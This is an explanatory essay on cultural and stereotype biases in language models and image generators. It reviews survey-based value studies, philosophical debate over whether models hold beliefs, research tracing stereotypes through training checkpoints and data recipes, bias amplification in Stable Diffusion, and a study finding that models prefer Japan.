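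GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models were on the self-expression side, near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They differed on the secular axis, with no trend over time. GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular than GPT-3, and Tao and colleagues suspect that the cause was the human ratings OpenAI had begun to use in post-training. This is speculation, because OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained its later models.

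They also told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance to Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36. The model had evidently learned enough about Jordan to come close on these ten questions when the prompt named the country, so a lack of data on Jordanians cannot be the whole reason its default answers were so far from Jordan's. For Finland, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The model's default answers nearly matched Finland's, but they did not come from an accurate picture of Finland, because the model did much worse when told to answer as a Finn.

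### Do models favour the country they come from?

If a model absorbs the values of the people who build it, a Chinese model should answer like Chinese people. In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele tested this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* on three models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish Bielik-11B-v3 and Qwen3-4B from the Chinese company Alibaba. They combined country, sex, age group and education into 63 personas, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium education level. Each model answered the question about God 100 times for each persona, and the researchers compared its answers with those of real respondents who fit the same description. The latest wave of the survey did not include Poland, so they used Slovak respondents instead of Polish ones. The table gives the average Wasserstein distances, on the scale from 0 to 1.

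| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3 (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its own country, and Qwen's results on Chinese personas were the worst of any model on any group. About half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, while Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8. Czolgowski and Iyasele find little support for the idea that models simply favour their country of origin.

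The other two models did best on Chinese personas, but this may be weak evidence that they understand China. Models tend to repeat one answer. When Bielik played the American man described above, it answered 5 in 90% of cases, though 37% of such men had answered 10. A repeated answer can come close to a population's answers only if most people agree. In the imaginary country, a model that repeats one answer can score no better than 0.33, which it gets by always answering 10. If the five people had answered 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5, a model that always answered 1 would have scored 0.11.

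This explanation works for Bielik but not for Gemma. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country. The Wasserstein distance is at least the difference between the two averages, and the Chinese average was 2.8. A constant 7 would have scored about 0.47 rather than 0.199, so either the description or the figure must be wrong.

Three small models and one question about religion are not enough to settle whether a model's values reflect its developer's nationality. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese chatbot ErnieBot and found distinct cultural outlooks. But a literature review in *Faithful or evasive?* describes a comparison in which the similarities between models depended more on how their developers had aligned them than on nationality. That would fit Qwen, whose high answers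 for every country look like an effect of post-training. A developer's nationality is at best a weak clue to a model's values, so a buyer who chooses a local model hoping for local values would have to test it.

Czolgowski and Iyasele also tried to correct the models. They trained Bielik for about 14 minutes on survey answers from the five groups it had represented worst, all of them American, leaving out every question about religion. Its distance from those groups on the question about God fell by 16.8%, but after the training, the five groups it represented worst were all elderly Chinese. Whoever makes such a correction also decides, perhaps without knowing it, which groups the model then represents worst.

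### How stable must an answer be to show a disposition?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that results like these may come from the questionnaire rather than the model. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Then they changed only the format, reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human answers varied between countries with a standard deviation of 0.114. The format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.

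Khan and colleagues found similar results with a less direct test. They had cover letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models which applicant they preferred. The preferences shifted when a model had to give its reasons first, and also when the prompt called it a career coach instead of a hiring manager. In another experiment, GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to choose between them but not when it could answer "no preference".

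Khan and colleagues also found that models were poor at answering as people from a given country. With a prompt that earlier researchers had designed for this purpose, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. With an automatically optimised prompt, they were still almost twice as far. Germans' answers would be a better guide to what Nigerians think than the answers of a model told to respond as a Nigerian. This does not necessarily contradict the success with Jordan, because Tao and colleagues reduced ten answers to two coordinates, where errors on single questions can cancel out, while Khan and colleagues compared answers question by question.

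A model whose answers vary with the wording and order of questions may still have cultural dispositions, because a disposition need not appear under all conditions. Sugar is soluble even though it does not dissolve in oil. People's survey answers also depend on wording and order. It is fair to require that changes that preserve a question's meaning shift the answers by less than the difference the researcher wants to report.

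By this requirement, the finding that GPT-4o is closer to Finland than to Jordan is fairly safe. The gap is almost 4 units on the map, and ten different descriptions of the respondent, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", had no systematic effect. The finding that it is closer to Finland (0.20) than to Andorra (0.21) does not meet the requirement. Even the first finding holds only for ten questions in English, the same ten that later researchers blamed for much of the apparent Western bias. Khan and colleagues do not consider such surveys fundamentally invalid, but they want researchers to publish their plans in advance and try to disprove their own results.

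The most stable result is that models understate the differences between cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that models predicted smaller differences in how societies judge everyday behaviour than the survey had found. The researchers also tried other wordings, response scales and languages. Prompts in the local language removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall, depending on the model, but every model still underestimated the differences. A tendency to understate cultural differences is therefore a more plausible disposition than a preference for any one culture. It also fits the study in which a model wrote nearly the same plot for 236 nationalities.

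Passing these tests would show only how a model answers surveys. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that such answers predict what a model does in everyday use. The Christmas suggestion is better evidence of GPT-4o's effect on Indian writers than any questionnaire, because it came from the kind of task in which the bias would matter.

### Names and wording that pass for culture

Studying what models write has its own difficulty, because a text can look local without being so. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 89,253 sentence completions, stories and news reports about 18 occupations from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. As in the surveys, the way the researchers asked made a large difference. In English, the models strongly followed gender stereotypes when completing a sentence about an occupation, but in news reports they mostly made the main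 character a woman, whatever the job.

Software picked out cultural markers such as croissants, Thanksgiving and the abacus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated each marker's relevance to English-, French- and Chinese-speaking settings from 1 to 7. In both stories and news, the markers on average scored highest for the language of the request, by 2.4 to 4.8 points. One could take this as evidence of cultural grounding, meaning that the models draw on what they have learned about a culture when they write in its language.

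Feng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to guess the text's original language from a marker alone. It was right 99.1% of the time with the original markers, 72.1% after they were translated into English, and 55.8% after names were also replaced with a placeholder. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so the classifier kept about a third of its original advantage over guessing.

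The first drop is unsurprising, since Chinese and French are easy to tell apart by their scripts. The second is more informative, since a story about Grandma Li and one about Monsieur Léon may differ in little besides the name. But the names of places and institutions can be part of a culture, so the placeholder may have hidden some cultural content. The evidence is also thin in places, as only 6.6% of the stories and news reports contained a marker that counted, and human ratings of relevance differed from the automatic ones by about 2 points on average. Feng and colleagues do not claim to have measured the texts' cultural authenticity. Their result is mainly a warning to evaluators that a developer could raise a model's score for cultural relevance by having it use more local names in otherwise identical stories.

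### What having a belief requires

Even if a model's answers were stable and carried over to its essays and advice, philosophers would still disagree about whether it held the values it expressed. Early in the debate, Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. Whether these words are merely misleading depends on what counts as a belief.

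According to interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can interpret as rational in light of them, whatever goes on inside. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, note that this threatens to imply that thermometers have beliefs. Dennett answers that the interpretation must explain the behaviour better than treating the thing as a physical system or an artefact would. On this theory, whether GPT-4o has secular values depends on whether attributing them helps us predict what it will do. If reversing the order of the options changes its answers, the attribution predicts badly, so the findings of Khan and colleagues are direct evidence that the model lacks these values, not merely that the survey is flawed.

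Narrow dispositionalism identifies a belief with a set of dispositions to act and to reason. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. This ties belief to desire, so it is awkward to say that models believe things but want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply both theories to language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and a way of making plans, and conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on either theory. In one simulated town, an agent whose written backstory included planning a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Those conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party.

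Eric Schwitzgebel adds conscious experience to the list, a view known as wide dispositionalism. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will refuse to wear them, think less of a friend's taste for wearing them, and feel revolted at the sight of them. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel holds that something without experiences could do only part of this and so would be at best an in-between case of a believer. On this view, if models feel nothing, they do not fully hold any value they express. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if aliens made contact, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

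Schwitzgebel accepts that people will need a word for the behavioural part of belief alone and suggests "belief*", though he expects everyone to drop the asterisk. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly uses "quasi-beliefs". Whether a belief is real or quasi hardly matters to someone who relies on a model's advice, since a quasi-belief that arranged marriages are wrong would skew the advice as much as a real one.

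Other philosophers require internal representations as well as the right behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that language models have them. One of their examples is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could tell from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, although nobody had shown the model a board or told it the rules. But Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models are consistent enough for goals to be the best explanation of what the models write.

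Another objection is mathematical. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that anything that works by predicting the next word will give incoherent probabilities, so it would accept each of a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. If interpretationism required perfect rationality, models would have no beliefs, but neither would people, whose probabilities are also incoherent. The question is therefore how much coherence is enough for belief, which is partly an empirical matter.

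### Do beliefs predict what models do?

Smolin and Wilder (September 2026) tested this in an experiment, reported in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them, and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

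For every case, each model responded to 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, in different formats. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief *z*, lay behind all 16 responses. For yes-or-no decisions they used the formula

log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*,

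where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and *b* must be positive. A stronger belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction is important because a sufficiently flexible formula could squeeze any behaviour at all into one number. To test the assumption, they estimated *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful concept for highly capable models but not necessarily for early ones. However, some of the weaker models, such as the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, were small rather than early, so the difference seems to depend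 on capability, not age.

They also tested whether framing affects the models' decisions, since it had been the problem with the surveys. For example, a bet might win 2 points if a player is the werewolf and lose 1 point if not, which makes it worth accepting if the probability that the player is the werewolf is above one third. An instruction to act whenever that probability exceeds one third should lead to the same decisions, and so should a statement that missing a werewolf is twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. Weaker models treated these three versions differently, and often needed to be more certain before they would bet. These differences had mostly disappeared in the strongest models. Khan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models might also answer their questions more consistently.

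But it does not follow that current models hold stable values. Whether a patient has kidney disease is a matter of fact, and a transcript contains evidence about who the werewolf is. The importance of God is a different kind of question, and a model with coherent opinions about kidney disease may have no settled view on it. Researchers could apply the same method to values by estimating a model's religiosity from half of its responses and trying to predict how it would advise a teenager who wants to leave the church. If the prediction failed, there would be little reason to say that the model held religious or secular values.

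It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning had come before. So the same model can come to different beliefs in different conversations. Chalmers accordingly thinks that we talk to something tied to the thread of a conversation, not to the model as such. But a cultural bias that appears across thousands of conversations belongs to the model, and a developer would have to retrain the model or change its instructions to remove the bias.

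Smolin and Wilder do not say whether these are beliefs in the full philosophical sense, and they say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are. They tested only single decisions, not long tasks. Even so, it is now hard to insist that the best models believe nothing, unless one thinks belief requires experience or some other feature that their behaviour cannot reveal.

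### Beliefs, intent and blame

Believing something is different from intending something. GPT-4o might have had a belief, or a quasi-belief, that an essay about a festival would probably continue with Christmas, but it would have intended to make Indian writing more Western only if it had that as an aim. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons, as when they ask a question because they want to know something. Nothing in the autocomplete experiment suggests that the tool offered Christmas for such a reason, since the likelihood of the word is enough to explain the suggestion.

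A system's response to obstacles can show whether it has an aim. If Indian writers had kept rejecting suggestions about Christmas and the tool had tried to steer them towards Thanksgiving, then towards American spelling, we might start to suspect that it had one. The agent that planned the party did adjust its behaviour to bring something about, so the claim that models never intend anything is too sweeping when it includes agents built from them. But the agent's makers had written that aim into its backstory. No one gave the surveyed models the aim of favouring Finland, and there is no evidence that they acquired it.

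In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a text has literal meaning only if it is produced with certain intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, GPT-4o's survey answers expressed no view about God. People would still use its suggestions in their essays, and they would mean what they wrote.

Blame requires more than beliefs and aims, since very young children have both and are not blamed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. The term implies neither human-like intentions nor moral responsibility. Evidence that a model has coherent beliefs therefore does not make it open to blame.

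Such evidence does bear on the developer's responsibility. For the best models, Smolin and Wilder found that the answer to a single question about probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. If a developer can learn how its model will decide by asking a few questions, it has less excuse for not knowing. Nobody has shown that this is as easy for cultural values, and a developer who relied on one survey in English could be honestly mistaken about its own model. After the work of Khan and colleagues, though, it could not reasonably claim that one survey was enough.

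## Stereotypes traced through training: is the bias in the data or in the model?

Testing a finished model can show that its responses are skewed, but not which stage of development produced the skew. If the skew comes from the data, the people to question are those who collected and chose it. If the model's design or later training adds to the skew, the developer has more to explain. Researchers argued for years about where bias comes from before they could trace it through a language model's training.

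### The quarrel of 2020

PULSE, software from Duke University, turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it used an image generator called StyleGAN to invent a new face that would match the original once pixelated, rather than sharpening the photograph. Many faces would match, so the photograph alone could not determine which one appeared. In Gabbrielle Johnson's terms, a bias settled this open question.

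Yann LeCun attributed the result to training on pictures of mostly white people. Timnit Gebru, whom Synced (2020) describes as technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was sick of this framing: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML [machine learning] to dataset bias" (AI Incident Database).

The online magazine The Gradient collected the exchange that followed. LeCun said he had never meant that data were the only cause of bias. He listed five causes: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, its training objective, and its deployment. He thought data were now the main cause because modern systems learn their own features from raw input, which leaves designers fewer chances to introduce bias. He recommended showing the system each category equally often during training. Someone replied that this was also an algorithmic choice. The computer scientist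 Charles Isbell objected that LeCun's framing shifts responsibility away from the designer.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, wrote the best-known reply. *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem”* (Hooker, 2021) argues that some designs do more harm than others even with the same data. Its examples include the length of training and differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect the people in the data. Noise that hardly matters for a group with a million examples can obscure the patterns in a group with a hundred. Hooker also doubted that better data would be enough. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument, developers would have to know in advance which attributes will cause harm and label all of them reliably, which they can rarely do. Even then, a system may pick up the same information from a proxy.

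LeCun conceded in his longer list that data were not the only cause. But neither side could say how much each cause contributes to a large language model's bias, because the open models needed to measure this came later.

### Measuring a stereotype in a half-trained model

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made such measurements on more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of language models whose developers publish both the models and their training data.

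An early checkpoint cannot yet answer questions, so Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigns to pairs of sentences. One of their two test sets, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". They divided the logarithm of each sentence's probability by the sentence's length, so that longer sentences would not score lower just because of their length. Suppose a model gives these two sentences log-probabilities of −33.0 and −36.4. They have 33 and 35 characters, so their scores are −1.00 and −1.04. The stereotyped sentence, the first, scores higher, so the pair counts as stereotyped. The bias score is the percentage of pairs that count as stereotyped. It doesn't measure the size of the difference within each pair, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one.

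To find out whether these preferences follow the data, the researchers counted words in samples of the training text. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how common each word is:

PMI = log₂ [(times together × total words) ÷ (times first word × times second word)]

Two words count as together if they are within 40 words of each other. One test sentence calls Italy "full of lazy people", and its counterpart replaces "lazy" with "diligent". Imagine a collection of a million words in which "Italy" occurs 1,000 times, "lazy" 2,000 times and "diligent" 1,000 times. "Lazy" is near "Italy" 16 times, and "diligent" is near it twice. The PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" is log₂(16 × 1,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000) = log₂ 8 = 3. For "diligent" it is log₂(2 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = log₂ 2 = 1. The difference of 2 means "lazy" turns up near "Italy"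 four times as often as "diligent" does, after adjusting for how common the two words are. The actual formula also adds 1 to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

### When the bias appears

OLMo 2 1B is a model with about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its bias score rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps (6.82%) of pretraining. The table shows the model's scores on CrowS-Pairs, in per cent.

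| Type of stereotype (pairs) | Before training | 7% of pretraining | End of pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types (1,677) | 46.1 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Race (508) | 52.6 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Gender (320) | 56.9 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| Nationality (216) | 38.4 | 50.9 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| Religion (111) | 20.7 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 44.1 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the overall rise during pretraining came in the first 7%, and almost two-thirds came in the first 10,000 steps, about 0.5%. A developer who runs such a test early can therefore find most of the problem while starting again would still waste little training.

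The models' preferences also followed the word counts. Before training, a pair's difference in PMI did not correlate with the model's preference. From step 2,000 onwards, the two had a consistent positive correlation in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B and on both test sets, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. In OLMo 2, the correlation largely survived post-training. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a stereotype is a frequent pattern in text like any other, and that a model learns it the same way it learns the rest of the language.

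They support this by showing that bias scores rose together with the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 on CrowS-Pairs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that climb early and then level off will be strongly correlated. The word counts are more convincing, since they explain differences between sentences at the same checkpoint. They still don't prove that the text caused the preferences, which would require training a model on the same text with the associations removed.

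The first column of the table gives a reason to be cautious about the measure. A model that had learned nothing "preferred" the stereotype in 20.7% of the pairs about religion. An untrained model gives every fragment of text roughly the same probability, so it probably favors whichever sentence splits into fewer fragments for its length. The final religion score of 44.1% looks like a slight lean away from stereotypes when compared with the usual standard of 50%, but it is more than double the untrained score. It is unclear which of the two is the right baseline.

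Post-training left the overall score unchanged, although the race score fell by about 3 points and the nationality score rose by nearly 5. The rise amounts to 10 pairs out of 216 and may be chance. Yahia and colleagues also examined the internal states of three post-trained models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They added noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference for "lazy". Then they restored the model's internal state at a single point and measured how much of the preference returned. In the post-trained model, a state copied from the base model restored the preference about as well as the model's own state did, and the same was true when they copied states from the post-trained model to the base model. This is unsurprising, because post-training had hardly changed the parameters. The typical similarity between the parameters before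 and after was 0.987 or higher in all three families, on a scale where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.

But a chatbot that has learned to decline a question about lazy Italians may still give "lazy" a high probability, and these tests would not detect the change in its answers. The researchers also tried a multiple-choice test, but the smaller OLMo 2 models tended to pick certain answer letters whatever the question. The finding that little changes after pretraining is therefore mainly about probabilities, in models with no more than 13 billion parameters. It does not hold for every bias, since some national preferences appear only after pretraining.

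### Same data, different models

If the training data alone determined a model's biases, two models trained in the same way on the same text would have the same biases. Yahia and colleagues could test this with ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differ only in their random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training data.

Overall, the ten models had similar CrowS-Pairs scores, between 48.8% and 52.8%. On stereotypes about physical appearance, however, they ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. The test has only 72 such pairs, so this gap of 19.44 points is a difference of 14 pairs (33 versus 47). If ten models chose at random on each pair, with the average score as the probability of choosing the stereotype, the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The gap was smaller for nationality (8.8 points) and race (6.7 points), which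 have more pairs.

The result is therefore poor evidence that a seed gives a model its own attitude to people's looks. It does show that the training data do not determine every answer, because two models trained on identical text must have disagreed on at least 14 of the 72 pairs. Nobody chose those differences, and a developer could not remove them by picking a good seed, since the seed that came closest to 50% on one test set was not the one that came closest on the other.

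The researchers then compared 25 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different data recipe. Some recipes used a different collection of web text, some left out one source, and others filtered or mixed collections. Leaving out Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both test sets. But it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two sets, although both are supposed to measure racial stereotypes. Either the sets measure different things or the changes are noise, and one seed per recipe is too few to tell which.

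Quality filters were just as unpredictable. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points in one collection and lowered it by 1.85 in another. Keeping only the 3% of a collection that another classifier rated most educational did have a large effect, lowering the score from 59.2% to 52.0%. On StereoSet, the second test set, the same filter lowered the score by only 2 points.

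Changing the data can therefore change the bias, but a curator cannot predict how from a source's reputation. On CrowS-Pairs, overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.77 points across data recipes and 1.21 across random seeds. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ in size, but it suggests that the choice of data mattered only somewhat more than the random seed. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers should tackle bias during pretraining instead of relying on post-training. Their results support intervening at that stage but offer little guidance on how to do it.

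The recipes also blur the distinction that LeCun and Gebru argued about. A quality filter shapes the data, but it is also a program that someone has to design, and that person decides how much text it keeps. Saying that the bias is "in the data" doesn't settle what curators owe the people the text describes.

### Swapping the post-training data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses experiments to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. It examines 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. In the framing effect, for example, someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates are equivalent. The 32 also include stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group.

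Each bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version containing added text that should not affect them. In one case, the model had to choose an allocation, and the altered version first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction typical of people.

The researchers started with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the collections of instructions and answers that their developers had used in post-training. They trained each base model on its own collection and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. If post-training data cause the biases, models that share a collection should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining causes them, models that share a base should.

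The base model mattered more than the post-training data. The researchers measured how well models fit into groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by post-training data, and 0.014 at random. Even 0.104 is a loose grouping, so a good deal of the variation has other causes. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had post-trained.

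People show belief bias when they judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion. On one test of this, the base versions of T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero. After their usual post-training, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When their post-training was swapped, most of the T5 models still had positive scores and most of the OLMo models negative ones. It seems that pretraining had left a disposition in each model that became visible only after post-training. Someone who tested only the base models would have missed this and blamed post-training for the bias.

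The experiment does not show whether that disposition came from the data. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and training text, and Itzhak and colleagues group all of these under "pretraining". To limit training costs, they also used a method that adjusts a relatively small number of added parameters, which could understate what full post-training can do. The Llama 2 and Mistral versions had full post-training, so the main finding probably does not depend on this method.

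Neither experiment measured bias towards one culture over another. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) looked for it inside three finished models. The researchers asked questions such as where Greeks like to go on holiday, and had each model turn its internal states into a list of associations. Associations distinctive of one country often turned up under another, in an uneven pattern that the researchers interpret as Western dominance. The effect was weaker for cultures with little text online, probably because the models knew little about them. A model can therefore look less biased about a culture because it knows less about it. Since the study tested only finished models, its results do not show at which stage of training the pattern arose.

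### How a model can exaggerate what it has learned correctly

Several researchers told LeCun in 2020 that systems can amplify the bias in their data. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen even though training rewards a model for matching the data.

Suppose 60% of the texts containing a certain sentence end it with A and 40% end it with B. A language model that has learned this perfectly gives A a probability of 0.6. If the program that produces the text draws at random from these probabilities, A will appear 60% of the time. But if it always picks the most likely ending, A will appear every time, even though the data were accurate and the model learned them without error.

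Many systems fall between these extremes, depending on a setting called the temperature. To apply a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Here the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so A appears 0.36 ÷ 0.52 = 69% of the time. Whoever sets the temperature, usually the developer or deployer, decides how much the system exaggerates. A narrow lead for Christmas in the festival experiment could have grown this way.

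The measure of error used in training can have a similar effect. In the 2020 exchange, El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that a system trained on the entire American population would produce different faces depending on whether it minimised the squared error or the absolute error. Suppose a system must give one answer for ten faces, six with a skin brightness of 0.8 and four with 0.3. The squared error is smallest at the average, 0.6, which matches none of the faces. The absolute error is smallest at the median, 0.8, which gives everyone the majority's skin brightness. El Mhamdi expected the absolute error to produce better results for Black people, but in this simple case it produces worse ones. He was right, though, that the same data can lead to different results depending on the measure, which an engineer chooses.

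### Is the amplification in image models real?

Showing that amplification is possible does not show how much of it occurs. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it in Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. They studied gender, for which they could sort large numbers of pictures automatically, though only into two categories. For 62 occupations, they compared the percentage of women in the training pictures (*T*) with the percentage in the generated ones (*G*):

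amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% in the generated ones. Their share was therefore 25 points from an equal split in the training pictures and 40 points from it in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification across all the occupations was 12.57 points, which seems to confirm that the model makes stereotypes worse.

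Seshadri and colleagues then found that the captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Researchers' prompts for image generators, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", leave gender out. Among the training pictures of engineers whose captions also left it out, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

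When the researchers excluded captions that mentioned gender, average amplification fell to 8.66 points. When they also chose captions worded like the requests, it fell to 4.35. When they used the training captions themselves as requests, it almost disappeared, at 0.68. The last figure is low partly because many captions said whether the person was a man or a woman, and the images nearly always matched. For captions without that information, amplification was 2.05 points.

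Seshadri and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent amplification comes from comparing unlike texts. This is a convincing account of what the model learned, although some amplification remained that they could not explain. But when a user types "engineer", only 10% of the engineers in the output are women, compared with 25% in the training data. As with cultural bias, whether the model exaggerates the skew depends on the standard of comparison. Its output does so relative to all the training pictures of engineers, but not relative to those whose captions resemble the request.

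Other comparisons are also mixed. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's images of coaches had about the same gender skew as the training data, while its images of designers were less skewed than the data. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) attributes amplification to model depth, which would make it partly a result of design.

Bias in Stable Diffusion is also hard to trace because the system processes the user's request with CLIP, a model made by OpenAI, which has not published CLIP's training data. Seshadri and colleagues therefore could not work out how much of the remaining skew CLIP contributes. *Fair Diffusion* reports that CLIP associates occupations with gender, and does so more strongly when the test also involves ethnicity. LeCun had warned in 2020 that anyone who builds on someone else's trained model takes on its biases. When that model's training data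 is unpublished, the developer has chosen a component without being able to inspect the data behind it.

The people who wrote "female mechanic" under a photograph did nothing wrong. They were describing it accurately for other readers. The skew arises when a developer uses those captions to train a model that will receive much shorter requests. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the captions to resemble what users type. The caption writers could not have known this would be necessary, but a developer can find out by comparing the captions with users' requests.

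## A preference for Japan that nobody is known to have chosen: who answers for an unintended bias?

A developer can compare captions with users' requests because it knows the two may differ. It is harder to say what a developer owes people when its model acquires a preference that nobody had thought to look for. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) report such a case in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*. They found a preference for Japan in language models, which earlier studies had mostly found to lean towards the West.

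### Asking models to choose a place

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues prepared 1,320 questions on 66 cultural topics, from folklore to trade, and translated them into 24 languages. Each question left the place open ("What values shape family life in region/place?"), and the prompt told the model to choose one. Eight models answered every question in every language. Another model then listed the places each answer mentioned, with about 98% accuracy on the 264 answers the researchers checked by hand.

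The models usually chose a country where the language of the question is official, such as Greece for a question in Greek. Excluding those countries, Japan came first in five models and the United States in two, and they tied in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick mentioned Japan most often. Over 31,680 questions, it made 20,775 mentions of countries where the question's language is official and gave no identifiable place 887 times. Among other countries, it mentioned Japan 2,701 times, the United States 1,074 and France 587.

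"Obsessed" is a little strong. English is official in the United States, so these totals leave out every American answer to an English question, which helps Japan. In the 22 languages where neither country is left out, the eight models together mentioned Japan 10,368 times and the United States 8,782 times, and each country led in 11 languages. But Japan also led in English, with 2,893 mentions to 2,028, even though the United States had the advantage there.

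Japan has about 1.5% of the world's population but received 27 mentions for every 100 questions in English, which is a large skew relative to its population. No single answer is wrong, because the prompt allowed any place, and someone who reads one answer about Japanese neighbours has no reason to complain. The skew is visible only across many answers, where most countries hardly appear. The study did not test whether the preference affects ordinary use, in which people seldom ask a chatbot to pick a country.

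### When the preference appears

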